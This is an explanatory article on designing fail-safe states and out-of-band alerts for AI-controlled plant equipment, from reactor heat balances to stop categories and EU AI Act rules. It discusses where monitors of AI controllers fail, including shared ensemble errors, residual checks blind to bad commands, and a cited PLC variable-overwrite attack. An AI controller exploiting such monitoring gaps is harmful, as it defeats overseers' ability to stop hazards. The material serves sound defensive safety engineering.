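# Fail-safe states for AI-controlled equipment, triggered by an alert outside the production network

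## How AI controls equipment, and what a separate safety alert adds

A fail-safe state, or safe state, is a condition in which a given hazard is absent or tolerably low, and in which the equipment can stay until people have worked out what went wrong. For example, a lift enters a safe state when its power fails and its brakes clamp shut. Engineers designed safe states for boilers, presses and chemical plants long before computers ran them. Some equipment now runs under an AI controller, a learned model whose outputs set or adjust how the equipment operates. When those outputs are wrong, something other than the model has to detect the error and bring the equipment to its safe state.

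The alert that puts equipment into a fail-safe state can travel over the production network, which carries ordinary commands and readings between controllers, equipment and operators' screens. It can also travel over an out-of-band channel, which does not rely on that network. The reason to use a separate channel is that a fault or intruder able to corrupt commands on the production network may also be able to delay, block or fake an alert sent over it.

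### The control loop and the safety system beside it

Most automatic control comes down to a loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and an actuator (a valve, a pump, a motor drive) changes the process so that the next reading lies closer to the target. The workhorse of industry is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which computes its output u from the error e, the gap between setpoint and reading:

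u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The terms respond, in order, to the present error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. The loop often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs a fixed program, writes its outputs and starts again, typically many times a second. Large plants connect hundreds of loops in a distributed control system (DCS).

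In a hypothetical chemical reactor, the reaction gives off heat, coolant carries the heat away, and an AI controller sets the feed and coolant flows. The normal temperature is 80 °C, and harm begins at 120 °C. If cooling stops completely, the temperature rises 4 °C a minute and reaches 120 °C after ten minutes. Engineers call this interval the process safety time, which is the time from a dangerous failure to the harmful event if no safety action follows. The example assumes a constant rate to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real reaction of this kind speeds up as it warms, so ten minutes is a generous estimate.

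AI can enter such a loop at three places. It can recommend a coolant flow, which an operator decides whether to enter. It can change setpoints, for example by lowering the target from 80 °C to 78 °C, while an ordinary PID loop still moves the valve. Or it can drive the actuators by setting the valve position itself. The operator in the first case and the PID loop in the second might catch a mistake, but direct control of the actuators removes both. In the reactor the AI sets the flows, so a bad choice affects the temperature with no ordinary temperature loop in between.

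Process plants have long used a safety instrumented system that is separate from the system running the process. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements, which are the valves, breakers or drives that physically carry out the safety action. It acts only when a set condition holds, such as a temperature above a limit. It then trips the process, meaning it automatically takes the equipment to its safe state. The separation matters because the safety system is there to catch control faults, among other things. If the controller's temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C, a trip that relies on the same sensor will also receive 80 °C, however hot the equipment gets.

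### Google's data centres

Google's AI cooling system went from giving advice to direct control within two years. DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory, reported that machine learning had cut cooling energy by 40 percent. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that the system at that stage made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to follow them. In August 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling the cooling on its own, and had been for some months.

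*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the program discards actions that would break safety constraints or in which it has low confidence. It sends the best remaining actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Average energy savings rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent over nine months, within an operating range that the engineers had deliberately narrowed.

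Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the plant then runs on its on-site rules and heuristics. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system also switches automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden jumps. The main drawback of switching off the AI seems to be higher energy use. In the graph that DeepMind published in 2016, the facility's energy overhead jumps back up as soon as machine-learning control ends. This is close to the best case for a fallback, because the old method still works. The five-minute cycle also suits a building full of water that warms slowly, but in the reactor, five minutes without cooling would use up 20 °C, half the margin.

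*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later test of the approach outside Google, at two sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or agent, to choose actions that earn a high reward, here low energy use. Every five minutes, the agent chose setpoints and which equipment to switch on or off. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller so that both ran in similar weather. The agent used 9 percent less energy than Trane's controller at a university and 13 percent less at a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. The local building system checked each action and could modify it. Luo and colleagues found that the managers' constraints sometimes combined to leave no permitted action. When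 no action was safe, the agent handed control back to the existing rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

The survey classes the two sites as field experiments, not a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's own data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or Google, call that system's core algorithm similar to theirs. The label matters little for safety, because in either case a learned model predicts the consequences of each action and the equipment depends on those predictions.

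Public sources don't make clear what Google's system looks like in 2026. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes growing use of AI for data-centre cooling, with the 2016 figure still the best-known benchmark and reported savings that operators can't always compare. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells such agents, says that its agent sends setpoints to the units that distribute liquid coolant among AI servers, and that it cut temperature overshoot by 75 to 80 percent compared with well-tuned PID control. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending it through its liquid-cooled fleet. These are a vendor's claims in a press release. Operators used to over-cool their halls as a buffer against the three-to-five-minute delay of PID control, and Phaidra presents warmer supply water as a benefit of the agent's stability. An operator who runs warmer water has less buffer when the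 agent has to be switched off.

### Yokogawa's distillation column

The best-documented case in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The control-systems maker Yokogawa supplied the AI, a reinforcement-learning algorithm named FKDPP that directly controls two valves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that conventional control had never managed those valves well and that operators had been adjusting them by hand about every 15 minutes.

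The team trained the model on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. In March 2023, after almost a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system and reported that it used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. By 2026 the column had run under AI control for more than four years, and ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that there had been no model-related problems.

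Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that several of the company's agents, which build on this algorithm, now run in Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that strips out acid gas), and its safety and interlock functions remain intact. An interlock is logic that blocks or forces an action when a set condition holds. AI control is also becoming an off-the-shelf feature. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announces a version of its main plant control system that supports "AI control" and includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026.

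At Yokkaichi the AI works within rule-based limits, and the existing alarms and interlocks stay active. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* were not worried about problems, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. But under normal operation, someone had to work the controls for these two valves every 15 minutes. Stopping the AI presumably gives that work back to the operators, who may be out of practice after four years. ENEOS's fallback for this column seems to depend partly on human skill, whereas Google's is a set of rules that runs automatically.

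According to the same interviews, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they might stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves were fine. An experienced person can tell when a learned controller is doing something unusual, but may not be able to tell whether it is wrong.

### Why a learned controller strains older safeguards

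Much conventional protection is designed to detect broken parts, such as a cut wire, a stuck valve or a dead processor. A learned controller can be wrong even when all its hardware works. In the system Luo and colleagues built, fixed rules had chosen the actions in the historical data, so many of those actions hardly varied. As a result, the model often learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant alone, regardless of the proposed actions. It still scored well on the usual error measure, even though its purpose was to choose between actions. The team found the fault only by testing sensitivity. For instance, they shifted the chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected.

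Ordinary software also goes wrong on healthy hardware, so the difference is one of degree. Engineers can read a fixed PLC program line by line and test it against a specification, but nobody can do the same with the weights of a neural network.

A learned controller's errors may also stay within ordinary limits. Suppose the reactor's AI sets the feed near the top of its permitted range and the coolant near the bottom. Each value is legal. Together they can release more heat than the coolant removes, and no check on single commands will object. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on actions, which their software could guarantee. They had another 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and so on, which it could only predict. It kept an action only if

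μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the predicted value of the constrained quantity, σ is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data, α sets how cautious to be, and u is the limit. (For a lower limit the signs reverse.) This is a sensible filter, and it makes the agent wary where its networks disagree. But μ and σ both come from the learned model. If all the networks make the same mistake, σ is small, μ is wrong, and the bad action passes. More constraints would help only so far, because facility managers could easily judge a particular situation and found it very hard to list every forbidden one in advance.

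The cooling agent and the plant also kept changing. The agent's model was retrained every day, so a three-month trial involved dozens of successive models. The team had no time to run each policy long enough, and in varied enough weather, to evaluate it reliably. The plant's sensors drifted, and the data jumped suddenly when technicians recalibrated some of them. The agent had learned to correct for some miscalibrated sensors, but such a correction could cause an error once someone fixed the sensor.

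Even when a model changes slowly, it can be unclear which version an approval covers. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa listed as a strength that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, the company said a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. An accident investigator would first want to know whether the two statements concern different shutdowns or whether one uses "model" more loosely.

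### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner bodies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The partners included the NSA, the FBI and the British, Canadian and German cyber agencies. The agencies use "operational technology" to mean programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

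The agencies advise caution with "active" AI, meaning AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want operators to limit such control where no human is in the loop. Operators should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. They should have fail-safe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Plants should add the new failure states, and how to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing safety procedures. The NSA's own announcement (NSA, 2025) lists fail-safe mechanisms among the key mitigations.

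The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because the models can fabricate plausible but false answers. That would rule out using a chatbot to decide whether the reactor should trip, but not every learned model near a safety function. The agencies' table of uses includes small pre-trained models inside PLCs for detecting anomalies locally and maintaining a known safe state.

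The guidance does not specify a separate trip channel. Its closest advice is to use "alternative sensor output" where AI is updating control logic, and to train staff to check the AI against other evidence such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. It also recommends one-way data transfers out of the plant, but these are meant to keep attackers from coming in through the AI system, and they carry no trip command to a valve. The agencies give no numbers for the thresholds, and all of their advice is voluntary. There is also some tension between relying on human intervention and warning that problems may develop faster than people can notice them. An alert operator with ten minutes to act might save the reactor, but many machines allow far less time.

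### From measurement to reset

A conventional high-temperature trip would eventually catch the overheating reactor, whatever the AI had done, but a separate alert can come earlier. The trip limit has to be well above 80 °C, or ordinary fluctuations would cause spurious trips, which are shutdowns when no hazard is present. A monitor, the device or program that compares the AI controller's behaviour with expected behaviour, can raise an alert while the temperature is still normal. The earlier warning matters because the reactor heats up by 4 °C every minute during a loss of cooling. However, the monitor can itself fail or raise false alarms.

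ENEOS has done well with limits, interlocks and watchful operators, and its four years of operation are good evidence of how well the AI runs. But because its staff report no failure of the model, there is very little evidence of how well the safeguards would catch one.

The whole chain has six steps. Suppose that the reactor's AI controller, for whatever reason, shuts off the coolant.

1. Measure. A temperature sensor that does not depend on the production network takes a reading. Two minutes after the coolant stops, it reads 88 °C.
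2. Compare. The monitor subtracts the value that a model of healthy operation predicts, 80 °C. The difference, 8 °C, is the residual.
3. Decide. Fixed logic settles whether 8 °C is too much, and whether to hand over to a fallback controller (a simpler, verified one) or to trip the process.
4. Alert. The decision goes out over the out-of-band channel, which still works if the production network is down or in hostile hands.
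5. Actuate. A final element moves and takes the reactor to whatever condition its designers chose as safe. Eight minutes remained when the sensor took its reading, and all the steps since then have to fit inside them.
6. Hold until reset. The equipment stays there until a person has checked it and deliberately releases it. Without this step, the AI controller's next command could undo the trip.

Separating one step of a safety alert from the production network does not make up for another step that still depends on that network. A dedicated cable for the alert adds little protection if the monitor takes its temperature reading from the production network, because the fault that stopped the coolant might also have left the displayed temperature stuck at 80 °C.

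## Choosing the safe state

An alert can only put equipment into a state that someone chose in advance. Switching it off is often the right choice, but not always. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) note in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that stopping all movement would probably be safe for a factory machine, but might not be for an aircraft in flight, a moving car or a pacemaker.

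### From a hazard to a safe state

Engineers first ask who or what could get hurt, and how. They then identify the energy or material that would cause the harm, such as heat, pressure, motion, a raised weight or a toxic gas. Next they look for a condition that removes or contains that energy or material, and work out how long the condition would last if the power failed and nobody came.

*Key Safety Challenges for the IIoT* (Industrial Internet Consortium, 2017), a white paper on connected industrial equipment, describes analytics software that controls the setpoints of a building's steam boilers to save energy. A command outside the proper range could overheat a boiler until it explodes. The heat comes from burning gas, so the safe state is a closed gas valve, which a spring can hold shut without power for as long as necessary.

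However, the consortium also points out that pipes can freeze if the temperature falls too low. In midwinter, the safe state for the explosion hazard slowly brings on the freezing hazard. A rough estimate of how long the state can last is

holding time = margin ÷ rate of drift

If the building is at 20 °C and loses 1 °C an hour, its pipes reach freezing point after 20 hours, though pipes in outside walls would reach it sooner. Closing the gas valve is therefore a good safe state for one night, but somebody has to restore the heat or drain the pipes within that time.

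Two hazards can also require opposite conditions at once. The consortium's example is a door control system, where fire safety requires open doors but security requires some of them to stay locked. No safe state satisfies both, so the designers have to decide which hazard matters more and protect against the other another way, for instance with a guard at the unlocked door.

### Tripping by removing power or by applying it

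Most trips work by taking power away, an arrangement called de-energise-to-trip. In a typical shut-off valve, an electric current or air pressure holds the valve open against a spring. When the current or pressure is lost, the spring closes the valve. Lift and crane brakes work the same way. A spring clamps the brake, and an electromagnet holds it off while the power is on.

The advantage is that many faults have the same effect as a deliberate trip. A cut cable, a blown fuse, a failed safety controller and a power failure all close the valve. The Industrial Internet Consortium describes an equivalent for communications, in which the devices at the ends of a failed channel take the system to a safe state. It calls this the "zero-current principle" and attributes it to IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. The consortium notes one drawback, which is that an attacker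 can force a shutdown by breaking the channel.

De-energise-to-trip doesn't cover every fault. A valve can seize, a spring can snap, and a relay contact can weld shut and keep the current flowing. Engineers still have to test the valve by moving it.

The opposite arrangement, energise-to-trip, leaves the circuit idle until the safety system applies power. It makes sense where a spurious trip would be dangerous. In a carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing system, for example, a broken wire should not release the gas, which can suffocate anyone in the room. But with this arrangement a broken wire leaves the room unprotected, possibly with no outward sign. Designers therefore pass a small current through the circuit to detect breaks, give it a backup power supply and test it regularly.

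The choice of safe state depends on which failure does more harm. The plant loses some production if a reactor's feed valve closes for no reason, but people may get hurt if it fails to close when it should. The valve should therefore close when it loses power.

### Stopping a moving machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

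- Category 0 removes power immediately, and the machine runs down by itself.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then removes it.
- Category 2 also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Most modern machines run their motors from an electronic drive, which can carry out these stops itself. *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a guide from the safety-controls maker Pilz, matches the drive function safe torque off (STO) to category 0, safe stop 1 (SS1) to category 1 and safe stop 2 (SS2) to category 2.

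With safe torque off, the drive stops supplying the current that makes the motor turn. A motor that is already turning then coasts for a time that depends on the machine. Safe torque off suits a level conveyor carrying boxes, which friction halts almost at once. The drive maker Schneider Electric's *Definitions* page explains that the function is meant to help prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor.

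For a heavy rotor that time can be long. The coasting time is roughly

t = J·ω / M

where J is the rotor's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation), ω is its speed in radians per second, and M is the torque slowing it down. Take an industrial centrifuge with J = 10 kg·m², turning at 3,000 revolutions a minute, or 314 radians per second. If friction supplies only 5 N·m, the rotor coasts for 628 seconds, which is more than ten minutes. If the drive adds 100 N·m of braking torque, the rotor stops in 30 seconds. Safe stop 1 therefore suits the centrifuge much better.

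Safe stop 1 also suits a robot arm working close to other equipment. According to a robot manual on ManualsLib's *A Glossaries* page, a category 0 stop may take the robot off its programmed path because each joint may brake as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the robot stays on its path, and the power goes off after one second or once the robot has stopped.

Category 2 is more contentious as a safety measure. *Stop Category*, a summary by the sensor maker wenglor, restricts it to changes of operating mode and rules it out for shutdowns in dangerous situations. Safe stop 2 partly addresses this objection because the drive monitors the stationary motor and reacts if it moves. It can suit a machine-tool axis that must hold its position while an operator measures the workpiece, but it is still a poor choice for an emergency stop.

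During a controlled stop, something has to steer the machine as it slows, and the AI that normally does this may be what has gone wrong. The drive should therefore store the braking ramp and have a timer that removes torque even if the ramp fails. If the ramp does fail, the machine could keep running at full speed until the timer runs out, so on a dangerous machine the drive should also check that the speed is falling.

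### When "off" is dangerous

*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from the German accident insurers' research institute, gives example circuits that apply only where removing the drive's energy leaves the machine in a safe state. It treats stopping and holding in position separately, and covers the problem of holding loads against gravity.

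A crane shows why. If the hoist motor loses its torque before the brake grips, the load starts to fall. In free fall it would drop

s = ½·g·t²

or about 20 cm in 0.2 seconds, by which time it would be moving at 2 metres a second. (A real hoist falls more slowly, because the load has to turn the gears and motor.) In a planned stop, the brake should close before the drive removes the torque. In a power failure the torque disappears without warning, so the brake has to be strong enough to catch a moving load. A scrapyard crane with an electromagnet is worse still, because without power it drops whatever it is carrying. It needs a battery.

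Heat causes the same difficulty, because switching off a source of heat doesn't remove the heat already there. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the safe state also required cooling, because radioactive decay went on heating the fuel. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power that cooling depended on, and three cores melted.

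An induction furnace, which melts metal with a water-cooled electric coil, has a smaller version of this problem. After an operator cuts the power, tonnes of molten metal remain next to the coil. Cooling water has to keep flowing, possibly for hours, or the coil may burn through and let water reach the metal, which can cause a steam explosion. In a gas-fired furnace, the order of the shutdown steps matters. MITRE's *Safety Controller* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, describes burner controllers that start planned or unplanned shutdown sequences. Such a sequence typically closes the fuel valves first and keeps the air fan running for a while to clear out unburnt gas.

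The safe state for a data centre is either full cooling or much less computing, because the danger comes from running servers without cooling. Suppose a hall contains 1,000 cubic metres of air and servers drawing one megawatt. The air weighs about 1,200 kg, and warming it by one degree takes about 1.2 megajoules. If the air absorbed all the heat, it would warm by roughly 0.8 °C every second. In practice, the racks, walls and remaining chilled water absorb most of the heat, so the rise is far slower. Batteries that keep the servers but not the cooling running through a power cut can make the overheating worse.

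Ventilation has no single safe state. A fan that clears methane from a mine has to keep running, since gas builds up without it. In a fire, the same fan might feed the flames or push smoke towards people. The safe state depends on which hazard has occurred, so an alert that carries only the word "stop" isn't enough.

### Equipment that has to keep working

Fail-safe equipment stops its normal work to become safe. Fail-operational equipment keeps working after a fault because it has no safe resting state within reach. For example, an aircraft's flight controls must work until it lands. Degraded operation lies between the two, with the equipment doing less or performing worse, as when a faulty car drives slowly to the roadside. Google's cooling plant enters degraded operation when it returns to its on-site rules, and a fallback controller would provide it in other plants.

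Fail-operational design needs spare channels. With two channels, a disagreement reveals a fault but doesn't show which channel is wrong. With three, the system can follow the two that agree. This works well for random hardware faults, such as a failed chip, but Klüver and colleagues point out that it works poorly for design faults, because identical channels are likely to make the same error under the same conditions. Their remedy is diversity, meaning channels with different hardware, software or developers.

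This is a serious limitation for learned controllers. Three copies of the same neural network, given the same readings, will make the same mistakes, which voting cannot catch. Three networks trained separately on the same data may do better, but their mistakes may not be independent. At least one channel ought to work on a different principle.

Klüver and colleagues also describe a cheaper arrangement for equipment that can safely stop. A test unit watches the working channel and can put the system into the safe state through its own output. This second path should be as independent of the working channel as possible. In that respect it resembles the monitor and the out-of-band channel, though Klüver and colleagues are writing about circuits inside a safety system. They note that some faults on the input side can still lead to dangerous behaviour. In the reactor, the monitor has its own temperature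 sensor to cover that gap.

### The risk in holding the last output

When a controller stops communicating, many industrial output modules can switch the output off, move it to a preset value, or hold the last value they received. Holding the last value keeps a half-second network glitch from jolting the process. It may also be the best choice for a slow process that settles by itself.

Holding the last output is a bad response to a faulty AI controller, because that output may itself be faulty. For example, if a reactor's AI shuts the coolant valve and the monitor then disconnects the AI, holding the last output keeps the valve shut.

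Smaller errors are harder to see. Suppose the last command leaves the coolant removing 10 percent less heat than the reaction releases. The temperature then rises by 0.4 °C a minute, a tenth of the rate for a complete loss of cooling. At that rate, the reactor takes 100 minutes to go from 80 °C to 120 °C. An operator who glances at the screen after five minutes sees 82 °C and a steady valve, and might reasonably think nothing is wrong.

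Holding a setpoint is usually safer than holding a valve position. If the AI's last setpoint was 78 °C and an ordinary PID loop moves the valve, the loop still responds when the reactor warms up. This depends on a sensible setpoint, so fixed limits should reject a setpoint of 115 °C. If the AI controls the valve directly, a reasonable rule is to hold the last value only after a loss of communication, only for a few seconds, and only if that value passed an independent check. When the hold ends, the output should move to its preset safe value.

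### The reactor's safe state

The harm in the reactor is a burst vessel or an escape of hot contents, which becomes possible at 120 °C. The energy comes from the reaction itself. A simple heat balance governs the temperature:

dT/dt = (heat released − heat removed) / (m·c)

Here m is the mass of the contents and c is their specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. At a steady 80 °C, the reaction releases as much heat as the coolant removes. If the coolant stops, the second term falls to zero and the temperature rises by 4 °C a minute.

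Closing the feed valve is necessary to stop new material from entering, but it would not prevent the accident, because the vessel already contains unreacted material. Suppose the reaction of this material would warm the contents by 60 °C if no heat escaped. If both feed and coolant stop at 80 °C, the temperature rises toward 140 °C. It passes 120 °C after ten minutes, with a third of the material still to react.

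The reactor therefore needs its coolant valve fully open as well. If full flow removes heat twice as fast as normal flow, it would by itself lower the temperature by 8 °C a minute. If the trip happens at 88 °C, two minutes after the AI shut off the coolant, the temperature falls by a net 4 °C a minute and is back at 80 °C two minutes later.

The stirrer has to keep running too, because it carries hot liquid to the cooled wall. Without it, the middle of the vessel can overheat while a sensor near the wall shows a normal temperature. Unreacted material can also settle into a layer and then react all at once when someone restarts the stirrer.

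The full safe state is thus feed shut, coolant fully open and stirrer running. Cutting all power to the reactor would achieve only part of it. A spring would close the feed valve, and another could open the coolant valve, but little or no water would flow with the pump stopped. The stirrer would stop too. An emergency button that cut all power would therefore set the vessel heating towards 140 °C.

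The coolant pump, stirrer, independent temperature sensor and safety logic therefore need a backup supply. At a constant rate, the unreacted material would release its heat in 60 ÷ 4 = 15 minutes. A real reaction slows as the material runs out, so some heat would continue for longer, and one hour is a more sensible minimum. If the pump draws 10 kW and the stirrer 5 kW, an hour of backup takes 15 kWh, plus a margin for ageing batteries. A raised water tank could replace the pump without needing electricity. An alert that shut down the whole site would have to leave these supplies on.

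The feed valve should close before the coolant valve opens, or at the same moment. If coolant flows while feed continues to enter, the vessel gets colder, the reaction slows, and unreacted material accumulates. When the vessel warms up again, that material might react and heat it by 80 °C or 100 °C instead of 60 °C. For the same reason, a low temperature doesn't prove the reactor is safe while the AI is still feeding it.

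The holding times for the six kinds of equipment below are rough, and a real design would calculate them for the particular site.

| Equipment | Hazard | Safe state | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example reactor | Runaway heating | Feed shut, coolant fully open, stirrer running | As long as the backup supply lasts; at least an hour needed |
| Level conveyor | Trapped hands or clothing | Motor torque off | Indefinitely |
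| Centrifuge | Contact with the spinning rotor | Braked to a standstill, then torque off, with the lid locked | Indefinitely |
| Crane hoist | Falling load | Spring brake clamped, motor off | As long as the brake holds; crew should lower the load soon |
| Building boiler | Explosion | Gas valve shut | Indefinitely for explosion; hours to days in winter before pipes freeze |
| Server hall | Overheating and fire | Full cooling, or servers shut down | Full cooling: as long as power and water last; servers off: indefinitely |

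### What NIST and the EU require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, which NIST calls controls. It is compulsory for US federal systems and optional for most private plants. Three of its controls are relevant to choosing a safe state.

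The text of SC-24, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, leaves each organisation to specify the known state, the failures that should lead to it, and the information to preserve. According to the guidance, failing to a safe state helps prevent injury and destruction, and preserving information makes it easier to restart. For the reactor, the state would be "feed shut, coolant fully open, stirrer running". The failures would include loss of the AI controller and loss of the production network. The preserved information would include the temperatures, the valve positions and the AI's last commands.

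Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* includes lost communication between critical components among the failures it covers. The procedures include alerting operators and giving them specific instructions, which may be to shut down a process, restore settings, restart the system, contact someone or do nothing. For the reactor, however, doing nothing would mean holding the last output.

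CP-12 covers safe mode, in which a system restricts itself to a few functions when it detects set conditions. This is closer to degraded operation than to a stop. A guide from the security company UpGuard, *CP-12*, lists nuclear power plants and air traffic control among the settings where safe mode applies, and advises defining it separately for each system. All three controls usefully require an organisation to write down its choice, but none helps it choose well. An operator could make a poor choice, such as "all power off" for the reactor, and still comply with SC-24.

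The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law and addresses the stop more directly. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". Article 14 requires these powers to be "appropriate and proportionate" but does not define a safe state.

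The wording of Article 14 leaves a gap for physical equipment, because it refers to halting the AI system. A provider could stop the reactor's AI software cleanly, leave the coolant valve shut, and claim to have complied with the wording. But the article's purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety, so a sensible reading would include the equipment. The article also concerns a person who presses a button, so an automatic trip needs a different legal basis.

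The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises that article of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act as requiring, among other things, that high-risk systems be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under the article, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they can choose another method. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions.

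Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

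The amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 14 and 15. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself still applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* by the certification company Intertek. Manufacturers may therefore have to meet the new machinery rules for about a year and a half before the AI requirements apply.

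It is less clear whether a controller like the reactor's would count as high-risk. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Under the amendment's preamble, AI intended solely for performance optimisation or automation does not fulfil a safety function. A vendor could describe the reactor's AI that way, but its failure could endanger people, so it seems to meet the second part of the definition. To count as high-risk, the controller would also have to belong to a product or use on the Act's lists.

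If a high-risk system is on the market before its compliance date, the requirements generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private plant that installs a high-risk controller in 2027 under the later deadline, and does not significantly change its design, could therefore run it for many years without Article 14 or 15 ever applying.

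## Detecting that the controller's outputs have diverged

A safe state only helps if something triggers it in time. The monitor that triggers it can check the AI controller's commands, the condition of the equipment, or both.

Checking the controller's commands gives earlier warning than checking the equipment's physical state. If the reactor's AI commands the coolant valve to close during a reaction, a monitor can flag the command while the vessel is still at 80 °C. A monitor that watches only the temperature can't detect the problem until the temperature rises. That delay of a minute or two is acceptable in the reactor, because harm takes ten minutes to develop. A robot arm moving at 2 metres a second travels 20 cm in a tenth of a second, so it may already have hit somebody by the time a position check raises the alarm. For equipment that fast, the check has to sit between the controller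 and the drive, and the drive should act only on commands that pass.

Equipment can become unsafe even when the AI's commands are sensible. If the coolant pump fails, the vessel will overheat even if the AI orders full cooling. A monitor has to check the equipment as well as the commands. Checking the equipment is enough by itself only when the combined time to detect the problem and reach the safe state is comfortably less than the process safety time.

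Both kinds of check need a definition of expected behaviour. Engineers can define it with fixed limits, a physical model, a second controller running on the same inputs, or a detector trained on past data.

### Fixed limits on value and rate

Engineers might set a minimum opening of 30 percent for the reactor's coolant valve during a reaction and let the AI close the valve by at most 5 percentage points every 15 seconds. If the valve is normally half open, the AI would need a minute to reach the minimum. The rate limit should apply only to closing, because the AI may need to open the valve quickly.

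Limits like these immediately catch gross errors, such as a garbled number or a valve slammed shut. The code is short enough for an engineer to verify by reading it. But the limits miss a wrong value inside the permitted range. If cooling is proportional to the valve opening, a valve at 30 percent removes only three-fifths of the heat. The temperature then rises by 1.6 °C a minute and reaches 120 °C in 25 minutes, even though every command was within the limits.

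*MARS* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) shows the same weakness on a small manufacturing line. A PLC classifies each workpiece, and a robot arm then carries it to storage or the discard station. The researchers took over a diagnostic program on the PLC that had permission only to read the classification. While the PLC was still classifying a good workpiece, the diagnostic program wrote "discard" into the shared variable, and the arm threw the workpiece away. "Discard" is a legal value, so no limit on values could have caught the error.

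### A physical model and its residual

A physical model predicts what a sensor should read. For a measured value y and a predicted value ŷ at sample k, the residual is

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

For a water tank, the prediction needs only the current level h, the flows in and out, and the tank's area A:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (Q_in − Q_out) / A

Here the flows are volumes per time step. The heat balance gives the reactor's predicted temperature in the same way. A large residual can reveal a stuck valve, a failed pump, a leak or a false sensor reading, because each breaks the usual relation between flows and temperature.

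The model can easily miss a bad command, though. Suppose the AI shuts off the coolant and the monitor feeds the AI's actual command into the model. The model then correctly predicts that the vessel will warm by 1 °C in the next 15 seconds. The reading matches the prediction, so the residual is zero. Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2019) make this point about hacked controllers in *Hide and Seek*. The process still obeys physics when the controller sends bad commands, so a purely physical check has limited use against them.

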